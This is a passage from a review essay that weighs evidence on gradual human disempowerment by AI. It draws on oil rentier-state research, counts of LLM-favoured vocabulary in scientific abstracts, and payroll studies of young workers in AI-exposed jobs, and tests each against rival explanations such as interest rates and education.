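Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that this was true only until the 1970s. Foreign companies had kept much of the oil profit until governments took over their countries' oil industries that decade. By one estimate, governments' share of the profit rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. After 1980, countries with little or no oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. Oil states had also made some progress towards democracy,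 so looking at them alone had hidden the effect.

The change around 1980 suggests that oil matters politically when the government collects the money. *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy* (Prichard, Salardi and Segal, 2018) supports this with better revenue data, finding that the effect comes from government revenue, not from resource income as such. The working paper of the same title notes that most earlier studies had never tested the theory's central claim, which is about the mix of tax and non-tax revenue.

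Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied the reverse change in 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then declined for at least ten years. Before the peak, their democracy scores followed the average trend for the sample. Fifteen years after it, their scores were about 9 points above that trend on a 100-point scale. The difference was about 13 points for countries that peaked after 1980, and about 20 for the larger producers among them, though there were only six of these.

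This is the sort of dated pattern that the AI hypothesis requires, but it does not rule out the rival fiscal explanation. Ten years after the peak, government revenue had fallen by about 10% of GDP. Rulers may have made concessions because they needed taxpayers again, or because they could no longer afford to buy support. The difference matters for AI because a government could replace labour taxes with AI revenue without ever running short of money.

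Guyana shows why predictions of structural AI risk should specify timing. ExxonMobil found oil there in 2015, and between 2018 and 2020 the government delayed an election and then refused for five months to accept defeat. *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll, 2026) points out that this happened before oil production was fully under way. It attributes the crisis to ethnic polarisation and winner-take-all elections. Others argue that merely expecting oil money can damage politics, and the same could be true of AI. Researchers who expect this effect should say so in advance, because otherwise a political decline at any date will seem to fit their prediction.

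Single cases and comparisons between countries both leave room for doubt. *Dutch Disease and the Resource Curse* (2026), a review, reports that recent studies with stronger methods suggest the resource curse is less widespread than people believed. One such method compares similar places within a country. *The Political Resource Curse Redux* (Jiang, 2024) revisits a study of municipalities just above and just below the thresholds that determine how much money they receive in transfers. The municipalities are otherwise alike, so a difference in their politics probably comes from the money. Researchers could use the same design if a government ever shared out AI revenue by a similar formula.

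### How far the oil comparison goes

The oil evidence indicates the direction of the effect, and that the effect takes years and requires the government to collect the money. It also suggests a different pattern from the one in the illustration. Andersen and Ross cite studies in which oil keeps autocracies in place but has no average effect on democracies. If AI revenue works like oil revenue, it should make autocracies last longer and have little effect on established democracies such as Norway. A prediction that rich democracies will stop listening to voters needs other evidence.

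The effect is likely to be small and therefore hard to detect. Andersen and Ross estimate that oil income explains only about 3% of the variation over time in oil producers' democracy scores after the mid-1980s. Most of the remaining variation is noise for this test.

AI also differs from oil in ways that could make its effect weaker or stronger. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) notes that oil production is tied to where the oil is, whereas companies present AI as something any country can grow. A government can seize an oil field, but it may struggle even to tax a company that runs its AI from abroad. That would make AI rentier states rarer. But oil states still need people to serve as soldiers, police and officials. If AI replaced them too, citizens would lose a source of influence that oil money leaves intact. Evidence from oil states is therefore relevant to the argument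 about taxes, but much less so to the argument about armies.

### The objection that people will fight back

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios are sociologically thin. They include feedback that speeds up the loss of influence but none that slows it down. They also assume that AI spreads fairly evenly around the world, and that people mostly let it happen.

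History gives reasons to doubt this. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI. Jedlička thinks today's threatened workers may be better placed to organise, because many are highly skilled. People also act on what they expect, so fear of advanced AI could set off a political upheaval that changes how companies develop it, well before it arrives. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity".

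Kulveit and colleagues describe several mechanisms, including competition between firms and between states, so the complaint that mechanisms are missing goes too far. They also discuss regulation, taxes and cultural resistance as possible brakes. Their best reply is that slowing the loss of human influence in one area can shift it to another. For example, voters might win generous payments for people who lose their jobs, but those people would then depend on the state. Resistance alone would therefore not show that people had kept their influence.

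But the reply can also make the theory untestable, because no outcome would count against it if successful resistance is treated as a shifted burden and failed resistance as disempowerment. The idea of shifted burdens needs its own prediction, for example that groups lose political influence as they come to rely on state payments. Pensioners seem to count against that prediction, since many depend on the state for most of their income, yet governments in many democracies are reluctant to cut their pensions. Defenders could answer that pensioners paid in during their working lives and have working relatives who vote. The prediction should then be about people who have not paid in and have no such relatives.

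Jedlička concedes that the paper does not give a procedure for building scenarios from its mechanisms, and that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest interrupts it. So the critique is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but it does not yet include a rival forecast testable against data.

Its point about uneven adoption helps the people it criticises, because if AI spread everywhere at the same speed, researchers would have no comparison group. Differences in adoption between the United States, Europe and China could provide one, although these places also differ in many other ways.

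Resistance complicates forecasts because people can react to a prediction about society in a way that makes it fail. Climate scientists have a version of this problem, since future warming depends on how governments respond, so they make predictions for a given level of emissions. Researchers could likewise make forecasts about AI for a given level of adoption and set of policies.

### Untestable, or not testable yet

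A claim is untestable if its supporters would accept any result as consistent with it. The claim that people are losing influence somewhere in society is nearly untestable in this sense. Kulveit and colleagues warn that growth and apparent prosperity could mask a loss of influence. This may be true, but it means that good economic news cannot count against the claim unless someone specifies which news would.

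Other claims are testable, but it is too early to test them. The hypothesis about taxes includes a condition that would refute it, but no government is yet known to have replaced much of its labour-tax revenue with income from AI. Research on greenhouse warming was in a similar position around 1980, when researchers had predicted the signal and roughly when it would appear but could not yet detect it.

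The claim that disempowerment would be permanent is harder to test, because nobody can observe permanence in advance. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that handing decisions to AI does not by itself disempower anyone permanently, because people may still be able to take those decisions back. Researchers can check whether organisations that have handed work to AI still have the staff, skills and legal authority to reverse the decision.

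Waiting is also risky if the theory is right, because a hypothesis that takes 15 years to test gives little warning. Some signs may come sooner. In the oil study, pro-democracy protests and electoral competition both rose significantly within six or seven years of the peak. *Meeting the Coming Wave* suggests that workers lose economic power when software monitors them or sets the price of their output, well before any of them appear in the unemployment figures.

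## Detecting AI's mark on scientific writing

Researchers cannot yet test most predictions about people losing influence to AI, but they can already detect a change in how scientists write. Databases hold millions of dated abstracts going back decades, and those from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 can serve as a baseline. Chatbots overuse certain words, such as "delve", so researchers can look for a rise in their use.

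### Excess vocabulary

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2025) uses a method borrowed from research on excess deaths. During the Covid-19 pandemic, epidemiologists estimated how many people would have died in normal times and subtracted that from the number who did die. Kobak and colleagues did the same with words, using 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from PubMed, dated 2010 to 2024. *Excess vocabulary* is their term for words that become much more common than earlier years would suggest.

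A word's frequency, p, is the share of a year's abstracts that contain it at least once. The team's preprint, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, which first appeared in 2024, gives the formula for the frequency they would expect in 2024 without chatbots:

q = p(2022) + 2 × max(p(2022) − p(2021), 0)

The formula adds the word's last yearly rise before chatbots to its 2022 frequency twice, once for 2023 and once for 2024. If the word was becoming rarer, the formula adds nothing and the expected frequency stays at its 2022 level. This is cautious because a higher expected frequency makes the excess smaller.

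Suppose 0.10% of abstracts contained some word in 2021 and 0.12% did in 2022. The expected frequency for 2024 is 0.12 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.16%. If 1.6% of abstracts then contain the word, the ratio of observed to expected is 10, and the gap between them is 1.44 percentage points. The ratio is useful for finding rare words, and the gap for finding common ones. In the real data, "delves" was 28 times as frequent as expected, while "potential" had one of the largest gaps, at 5.2 points.

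Neither number takes account of how much word frequencies usually vary, so neither is a signal-to-noise ratio. Random sampling adds little variation. In a year with a million abstracts, an expected 0.16% is 1,600 abstracts, and chance would typically change that by only about 40. Changing fashions in research matter much more, so Kobak and colleagues repeated the calculation for every year from 2013 to 2023. Before 2020, no word had a gap above one percentage point. They counted 190 excess words in 2021, during the pandemic, and 454 in 2024.

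### Why style words point to AI

Causes other than AI can also produce a large excess. In 2017 "zika" was 40 times as frequent as expected, a higher ratio than "delves" reached in 2024. Kobak and colleagues therefore sorted the excess words into content words, which name what a paper is about, and style words, which an author could replace without changing the subject. They sorted the words without seeing which year each came from.

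The excess words were almost all content words during the pandemic, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir", but almost all style words in 2024, such as "intricate" and "notably". Two-thirds of the 2024 style words were verbs. An epidemic or a new drug gives scientists something new to write about, so it mainly adds content words. A tool that rewrites sentences on any subject should mainly add style words, across many fields at once. This difference helps to separate the two causes, much as cooling in the upper atmosphere helps to distinguish warming caused by carbon dioxide from warming caused by a brighter sun.

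Sanger and Maurer (2026), in *Have Large Language Models "Enhanced" the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?*, found a similar contrast in 149,452 engineering abstracts from 2000 to 2025. Interest in climate change never raised the yearly frequency of "sustainable" more than 96% above its expected level, whereas "underscore" was about 2,600% above its expected level in 2025.

The test has a weakness that the climate fingerprints did not, because Kobak and colleagues picked their style words from the 2024 abstracts, after the change had happened, whereas climate scientists took their patterns from models. Other groups have taken the pattern from AI output by asking chatbots to write or revise abstracts, but their estimates depend heavily on the chatbot and the instructions. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026)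 cites two such studies of computer science abstracts from early 2024, which put AI use at 18% and 35%.

### From word counts to a share of papers

Each abstract counts only once towards a word's frequency. If the share of abstracts containing "potential" is 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, and AI is the reason for this gap, then chatbots must have helped with at least 5.2% of abstracts. Kobak and colleagues raised this minimum by counting abstracts that contain at least one word from a group. A group of 291 rare style words gave a gap of 13.6 points, and a separate group of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4. They concluded that AI had helped with at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024. For comparison, four pandemic words, including "covid", had a combined gap of 6.9 points in 2021.

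The true share is probably higher, because some abstracts that went through a chatbot contain none of these words, and others contain words that the author would have used anyway. Holzwarth and colleagues express this as a mixture, where s is the share of papers written with AI:

observed frequency = (1 − s) × human frequency + s × AI frequency

Solving for s gives

s = (observed − human) / (AI − human)

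Researchers can project the human frequency from earlier years. They can't observe the AI frequency directly, but it cannot exceed 100%, so s must be at least (observed − human) / (1 − human). In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained "these", compared with an expected 33%. The plain gap is 17 points, while the new formula gives a minimum of 0.17/0.67 ≈ 25%.

Holzwarth and colleagues tried many groups of words and kept the one that gave the highest share of papers with signs of AI help. Almost every paper contained at least one word from that group, so the assumption that all AI-assisted papers contain one was close to the truth, and they treated the result as an estimate rather than a minimum. In 1.19 million full papers from 2017 to 2025, the estimated share rose to 89% by December 2025.

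This estimate is more sensitive to errors in the projection than the plain gap is. If 99% of papers contain a word from the group and the projection without AI is 94%, the formula gives 0.05/0.06 = 83%. If the projection should have been 97%, the estimate falls to 67%. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, over 70% of respondents reported using AI for help with writing, which offers some outside support.

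Length also affects the result, because a longer text has more chances to contain any given word. Kousha and Thelwall (2025), in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, found "underscore" in 44% of biomedical review articles in 2025 but only 30% of research papers, and suggested that length explained part of the difference. To control for length, Holzwarth and colleagues compared 255-word passages from each section of a paper. In December 2025 they estimated AI use at 68% for discussion passages and 32% for methods passages.

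### Looking for false alarms before ChatGPT

The most thorough test of the method is Lee (2026), *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, which covers 398,296 Korean abstracts from 2018 to August 2026. Lee fitted a straight line to each word's frequency from 2018 to 2022 and extended it to later years. A verb meaning "suggest" appeared in 21.4% of the 2026 abstracts, compared with a projected 5.3%.

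To learn how large a gap could appear without AI, Lee ran the same analysis on years before ChatGPT, as a control run in which the correct result was zero. This revealed an error. Phrases such as "conclusion and suggestions" seemed about 33 times as frequent as expected because some journals had started printing section labels in their abstracts. After Lee removed the labels, the largest gap for any style word in 2022 was 0.7 points.

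False alarms grew as Lee projected further ahead. The 2026 figures rely on a projection four years beyond the baseline. In the only pre-ChatGPT test at that distance, which projected from 2017 and 2018 to 2022, one common word had a false gap of 6.3 points. Lee then counted only words at least 1.5 times as frequent as expected, which cut the largest false gap to 2.2 points. The real gap for "suggest" in 2026 was 16.1 points. The test is an imperfect match for the 2026 projection because it used two baseline years instead of five, but that should make the test harsher.

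Lee chose the groups of words using half of the journals and measured the gap in the other half, so that the words were not tested on the same data used to choose them. Climate scientists build a fingerprint with one set of control runs and test it with another for the same reason. The gap was 33.0 points in 2026, while no comparable test on earlier years gave more than 2.9.

Sanger and Maurer used the early years to set a rule that flags an abstract if it contains at least two common and two rare marker words. The rule flagged 0.2% of abstracts from 2000, 1.5% from 2022 and 18.8% from 2025. They chose it partly to keep the average before 2023 below 1%, so the low early rates are not independent evidence. But the slow rise before ChatGPT shows that engineers were already adopting some of these words. Their main estimates, in the table below, compare 2024 and 2025 directly with 2022, so they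 probably include a little of this older trend.

| Study | Texts | Method | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (to August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kobak and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | Gap | 13.5% | – | – |
| Sanger and Maurer | Engineering abstracts | Gap | 15.3% | 26.9% | – |
| Lee | Korean abstracts | Gap | 7.8% | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| Lee | Korean abstracts | Mixture | 9.3% | 41.9% | 72.1% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | Mixture | 31% | 53% | – |
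| Holzwarth and colleagues | Full biomedical papers | Mixture | 52% | 77% | – |

Much of the spread in the estimates comes from the method. The two methods give 33% and 72% for the same Korean abstracts from 2026. All the studies show the share rising quickly, but its size remains uncertain.

### A fingerprint that changes

Lee also checked whether AI uses the words that became more common, by having five AI models write 1,437 Korean abstracts from the titles and texts of 2019 papers. The models used most of these words nearly as often as the real 2026 abstracts did, or more often. The main exception was "structural", which appeared in 2.4% of real abstracts in 2022 and 15.1% in 2026, but in no more than 6% of any model's abstracts. Other AI tools may favour the word, or Korean scholars may have taken it up by themselves.

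The words typical of AI models also changed over time. Lee tracked 33 well-known English markers, including "delve" and "intricate", in the English abstracts of the same Korean articles. About 10% of these abstracts contained at least one marker before 2023, 41% did in 2025, and only 32% did in 2026. Between 2025 and 2026, the share containing words from a newer group rose from 49% to 64%. Anyone tracking only the original list would have concluded that AI use was falling. Authors may also avoid words that have become notorious. Publishing carbon dioxide's fingerprint doesn't change it, but researchers who track AI's effect on language have to keep updating their word lists and testing each new one for false alarms.

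### Changes beyond vocabulary

Features that fewer people notice may be more stable. Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, measured word length, punctuation and sentence structure in the abstracts of 638,937 preprints, papers that authors post online before peer review. The preprints covered AI, statistics, biology and medicine. For each feature, they fitted a line to the monthly averages that could jump or bend in November 2022:

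y = β₀ + β₁t + β₂I + β₃T + noise

t is the number of months since the start of the record. I is 0 before November 2022 and 1 from then on, and T is the number of months after that date. β₁ is the trend before November 2022, β₂ is the jump at that date, and β₃ is the change in the trend afterwards. Statisticians call this an *interrupted time series*. The margins of error allow for correlation between neighbouring months.

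In all four fields, the trend turned towards longer words and less deeply nested sentences. Use of "delve" rose and then fell, so its trend showed no significant lasting change.

Hubarava and Ineichen also tried earlier dates for the bend. They often found a change at those dates too, because scientific writing was already evolving, but the change was largest at November 2022 in 19 of 20 comparisons. They decline to attribute the changes to AI, since translation software, editorial habits or fashion could have contributed. In the terms of the IPCC's 2001 report, this is close to detection without attribution.

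The vocabulary studies support a stronger conclusion, that AI very probably caused much of the change in word use. Hundreds of style words rose abruptly in frequency, many of them words that AI models have been shown to use unusually often, and tests on earlier years found nothing similar. How AI caused the change is less clear, because researchers may have picked up these words from their reading and used them without a chatbot's help. In that case, AI would still be the original cause, but the gap between observed and expected word use would no longer give a minimum for the share of papers written with AI.

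One of Lee's results suggests that much of the change came from rewriting whole abstracts. In 2026, a plain Korean verb meaning "take a look at" appeared in 7.3% of abstracts that contained one of five words that were becoming more common, and in 12.7% of the others. The two groups showed no such difference in 2019. If authors were picking up new words one at a time, old and new words should appear together more often, though an author who had absorbed the whole style could also produce this pattern.

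### Prose and influence over ideas

The cultural part of the gradual disempowerment thesis would predict that people lose influence over scientific ideas, but none of this shows that they have. An author can have a chatbot correct every sentence and still choose the question, the method and the conclusion. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated AI use in 2025 at 37% for papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72% for the rest. AI may remove a language barrier for many authors in the second group and so give them more influence over their field.

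The higher figure for discussion sections is more concerning because authors interpret their results there. But word counts do not show whether a chatbot supplied an interpretation or only reworded one.

Hedging words such as "might" and "possibly" affect a paper's content more directly, since removing one makes a claim stronger. Sanger and Maurer found fewer of them in engineers' abstracts from 2024, especially in those their rule flagged. If AI removes hedges and authors accept the edits without noticing, it has changed what their papers claim. The evidence is mixed, however, as Hubarava and Ineichen found that the trend in hedging turned downwards in AI, statistics and biology but upwards in medicine.

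Researchers could test this more directly by giving scientists the same results, asking them to record their conclusions, and then having a random half write the paper with AI. If the AI group's published conclusions moved further from their recorded ones than the other group's did, and in a consistent direction, that would be evidence that AI had influenced their ideas.

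## Testing for an effect of AI on young workers' jobs

Jobs bear more directly on human influence than prose style does, because people have influence partly through employers' need for workers. Since late 2022, employment among young Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen relative to that of other young workers. Economists have measured this change in payroll records but disagree about its cause.

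### How the payroll study works

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly records from ADP, a large US payroll company. Its main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026, at firms that stayed in the data throughout. A second sample, of firms present since January 2018, adds three earlier years.

The researchers sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compare the groups' employment growth within each age band. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had also grown by 10% (0.89/1.10 = 0.81).

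If the exposed occupations were simply in decline, their older workers should have lost jobs too, but employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. The gap for young workers opened through reduced hiring, since they did not leave exposed jobs at a higher rate than before.

Some versions of the analysis also control for shocks to each firm. If a software company cuts its young staff by 10% in every kind of job, the regression attributes the loss to a firm-wide shock. If the company instead cuts young programmers by 18% and young drivers by 8%, the regression can attribute the 10-point difference to exposure. This control cannot remove a shock that hits one occupation across many firms.

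The evidence is observational, since nobody assigned AI to some firms and withheld it from others. In Fast Company's *How generative AI is reshaping prospects for Gen Z* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson said, "we're just observing what happened".

### Measures of exposure to AI

The study's main measure uses GPT-4's ratings of how much language models could take over or speed up each occupation's tasks, whether or not anyone uses them that way. A second measure, the Anthropic Economic Index, counts how often people ask the chatbot Claude for help with each occupation's tasks. It also separates uses that replace a person's work from uses that assist it.

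These measures can give different results. In a 2026 review from Brookings, a US think tank, several clerical occupations rank high on exposure but low on current use. DG Trésor, the French Treasury's economics department, has collected estimates ranging from 5% to 60% for the share of jobs exposed to AI.

The payroll result depends less on the choice of exposure measure. With five other measures, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed group still fell by 10 to 13%. In the usage data, employment growth for this age group was about 10 points lower for each standard deviation increase in the use of AI to automate work, and the effect shrank steadily with age. Using AI to assist workers had no such link to employment growth. The fall was also steepest in the states that use Claude most.

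However, none of these measures records which employers adopted AI, so the study has no equivalent of Keeling's record of the cause.

### What changed between versions

Marginal Revolution's *Is AI making it harder to enter the labor market?* (2025) quotes the first version's headline result, a 13% relative decline for young workers in the most exposed occupations. Later reported figures were 16% and then 19%, but the three numbers measure different things.

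| Version | Data up to | Headline gap | Controls for shocks to each firm? | Gap by the 2026 measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | Yes | 15% |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | Yes | – |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% | No | 19% |

Measured the same way, the gap widened from 15% to 19% in eleven months. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues switched to the simpler measure because it requires no modelling choices.

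The estimate with firm controls has weakened for the most exposed group, where an effect of AI should be easiest to find. In the first version, the estimated fall was 11.7 log points, which are close to percentages for changes of this size. The researchers then matched job titles to occupations more accurately and filled in missing occupation codes. With the same rules for including firms and data up to June 2026, the fall is 5.3 log points and no longer statistically significant. For the second most exposed group, the fall grew from 10.5 to 12.8 log points and remained significant. Under looser rules that include more firms, the falls are significant for both groups, at 6.8 log points for the most exposed and 11.3 for the second most exposed.

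Other findings have held up since August 2025. Total employment is still growing, older workers in exposed jobs show no comparable gap, and the declines are still largest where AI automates tasks. Base pay has changed little, although the data leave out bonuses and shares. The gap also remains when the researchers exclude technology firms.

### How the total can look normal

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, looked for disruption across the whole US labour market. It measured how much the mix of occupations had changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, and compared this with similar periods after the arrival of computers and the internet. *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, published by Brookings, reports that the mix had changed only slightly faster this time, and that the faster change began before ChatGPT's release. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium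 and low exposure to AI had stayed steady.

This does not contradict the payroll study. In November 2022 the two most exposed groups accounted for about 57% of the jobs held by 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP sample. Employment in those two groups then fell by 11%, which removed about 6% of the age band's jobs. Growth in the other groups replaced about 4%, so the band's total fell by 2%. The band makes up less than a tenth of all workers in the sample, so the jobs lost in the two most exposed groups were less than 0.6% of all jobs. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% over the same period.

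The mix of occupations also doesn't reflect workers' ages, so it stays the same if a firm fills a programming job with a 40-year-old instead of a 23-year-old. The Yale researchers say their method might miss a small disruption to the job market but would detect a severe one.

Unlike a climate control run, their comparison periods also include outside causes of change. Computers and the internet were changing work at the time, so AI's effect could be as large as theirs and still look normal. The comparison is good evidence against an unusually fast upheaval, but much weaker evidence that AI has had no effect.

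### The interest-rate explanation

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue that the payroll study detected an ordinary hiring slump. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI, but they base their argument on dates and data that others can check.

Iscenko and Curto Millet analysed 238 million US job adverts and found that adverts for the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates that March. It had raised them by more than 5 percentage points by the summer of 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). About 38% of workers in the most exposed group, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed group, are in information, finance and professional services, which Iscenko and Curto Millet consider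 especially sensitive to borrowing costs.

They also doubt that companies could have replaced staff so quickly. Almost half of the decline the study showed for young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI did not release a business version of ChatGPT until that August. In late 2023, fewer than 10% of large firms planned to use AI to produce goods or services within six months.

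A hiring slump can shrink the youngest age band most even if employers treat every age alike. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, where employers hire nobody and dismiss nobody for a year. The band of 22- to 25-year-olds shrinks by a quarter because its 25-year-olds turn 26 and nobody replaces them. Every older band stays the same size because as many people enter from the band below as leave.

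The two explanations predict different patterns:

| | AI replaces entry-level work | Interest rates cause a hiring slump |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the decline | After firms adopt suitable tools, from 2023 or later | Spring 2022 |
| Occupations | Those where AI automates tasks | Those sensitive to borrowing costs |
| Job adverts | Junior adverts fall more than senior ones | Both fall together |
| Firms and places | Largest falls where AI use is highest | No link to AI use once rate sensitivity is the same |
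| Later years | The gap keeps growing as AI improves | The gap levels off, then narrows as hiring recovers |

Job adverts are evidence for the slump as the explanation, because junior and senior adverts in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel and the junior ones stabilised sooner. But adverts are an imperfect guide to employment. They also fell more in exposed occupations in early 2020, yet in the payroll data young workers in those occupations did better than others during the pandemic.

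### The authors' reply

*Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026), a reply from the payroll study's team, used published estimates of how employment in each occupation responds to interest rates. It found that occupations more exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. The gap also appeared in both the more and the less rate-sensitive occupations.

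This weakens the interest-rate explanation but does not refute it. The estimates come from rate changes before 2020, mostly measure effects on goods-producing industries, and do not distinguish young workers from old. They may therefore miss how the 2022 increases affected young office workers.

With firm-level controls, the decline became significant only in 2024, and the authors accept that other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier fall. AI is a more plausible cause of a decline that began in 2024, because companies had suitable tools by then. But the later start also means that AI can't account for the whole gap since November 2022.

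They add in the August 2026 version that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. This is weaker evidence than it seems. If hiring in the imagined occupation falls by 20% and stays at that level, the youngest band shrinks by 5% of its original size each year for four years, until all its members were hired after the drop. A single drop in hiring in 2022 could therefore widen the gap until 2026, and until 2027 if hiring kept falling for another year.

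They have a better answer to the argument about ageing. Young people usually enter exposed jobs later because more of those jobs require a degree, so the 22–25 band in those jobs depends more on new hires. But the researchers found a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that do not require a degree, where entry ages differ less.

### Education and remote work

Like interest rates, the pandemic and remote work could explain the fall in young workers' employment without AI. The pandemic disrupted the education of people now entering the labour market, and remote work may have made firms less willing to train beginners. The table shows how much employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell in the most exposed group relative to the least exposed, after the researchers adjusted for each influence. The last column shows this relative fall divided by its standard error.

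| Adjustment | Gap (percentage points) | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.7 | 1.4 |

Controlling for education halves the gap. In the least exposed group, no occupation has more than 35% graduates, so the data contain few cases that could separate the effect of exposure from that of education. Climate scientists have the same problem with greenhouse gases and aerosols, whose patterns overlap.

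Adjusting for education could also remove part of a real effect. Language models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so the share of graduates in an occupation may partly measure how much of its work AI can replace. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues therefore treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range.

The remote-work result depends on which data are used. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler used online professional profiles and job adverts, and found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent link between AI and young workers' jobs. When the researchers who had used payroll data followed the same method as closely as they could, the link with AI remained and the link with remote work shrank.

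### Evidence from other countries

In October 2026, *Generative AI*, a Banque de France study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reported a similar pattern in France. Since the end of 2022, firms' hiring of young people on permanent contracts has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Fewer contracts also ended, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

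France therefore shows the same combination of weaker hiring for the young and a stable total, under different employment laws. This does not establish the cause, because the European Central Bank also raised interest rates sharply in 2022 and 2023, and Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) points out that the French jobs best suited to remote work are also the easiest to automate.

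In Canada, by contrast, Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. This does not rule out a smaller effect of AI alongside other causes, which would show up as a larger fall in jobs exposed to AI than in other jobs.

If AI is hurting young workers' job prospects, the effect should appear early in Norway, where 35% of workers used generative AI at work in 2025, the highest share in Europe and more than twice the EU average. *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026) reports that researchers compared young workers in more and less exposed occupations using three methods and found no evidence that AI had made the young particularly vulnerable. In Sweden, by contrast, young people have fared worse in exposed jobs while employment of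 older workers has risen, according to *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (Örebro University, 2026). The Swedish researchers attribute the overall fall in job adverts mainly to a weaker economy.

### Has anyone detected a change?

Detection requires a change larger than ordinary variation would produce. In the ADP sample, the unadjusted gap is five times its standard error, so chance differences between occupations are unlikely to explain it. But that standard error does not measure how much young workers' employment in these occupations usually diverges over several years.

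The study's only earlier record runs from January 2018 to November 2022 and includes a pandemic. It is long enough for only one separate stretch of 43 months, the length of the period under test. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, employment of young workers in the most exposed group rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It then fell by about 30 points, ending about 17 points below its pre-pandemic level. The decline was therefore more than a return to normal, but the 17-point drop below that level is not much larger than the 13-point rise, which happened without generative AI.

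How far the result applies outside ADP's clients is also uncertain. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap for 2022 to 2024 is 2.2 points, with a 95% interval from a 5.5-point fall to a 1.1-point rise, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data. The two sources give similar gaps for professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in exposed jobs than in others. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain part of the difference.

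Economists have measured a divergence among young workers in white-collar industries. It probably exceeds normal variation, but the baseline is too short for them to be confident of that. The evidence for the US economy as a whole is weaker.

### Has anyone attributed it to AI?

Attributing the change to AI also requires showing that it fits the pattern AI should produce and doesn't fit other plausible causes. The evidence fits AI fairly well. The gap is largest for the youngest workers, in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and in states with heavy AI use. A slump caused by interest rates would not obviously produce all three patterns.

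The researchers first reported the age and automation patterns in August 2025, and both have persisted in newer data. But their main figures still measure change from November 2022, so they include the data in which the researchers first found the patterns. Analyzing only the months since August 2025 would be a cleaner test. Nobody predicted the size of the effect beforehand, so researchers also can't do the equivalent of checking whether a scaling factor is close to 1.

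Other explanations have not been ruled out. Education accounts for up to half of the gap, and a hiring slump that began in 2022 could explain much of the early decline. The estimate with firm controls has also become less stable. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues describe their findings as descriptive facts, not causal estimates. AI has probably contributed to the decline since 2024, at least in white-collar work, but nobody yet knows how much, and the evidence does not meet the conditions for attribution.

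### What data would decide it

The most useful missing evidence would come from applying the same ranking of occupations to the recessions of 2001 and 2008. This would show how far young workers in these jobs fall behind when hiring slows without generative AI. A similar gap in those years would favour Iscenko and Curto Millet's explanation. The ADP sample starts too late for this test, and public surveys include too few young people in each occupation, so researchers would need older payroll or tax records.

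Records of which firms use AI would also help. ADP's data are anonymous, so the Stanford team cannot link them to firms' AI use. Studies that can make this link have produced conflicting results. Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini Maasoum followed 62 million workers at 285,000 US firms and found that junior hiring slowed sharply from early 2023 at firms that adopted AI, according to AI World. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard also found a decline for early-career workers, but when they compared workplaces, they found no sign that AI had caused it.

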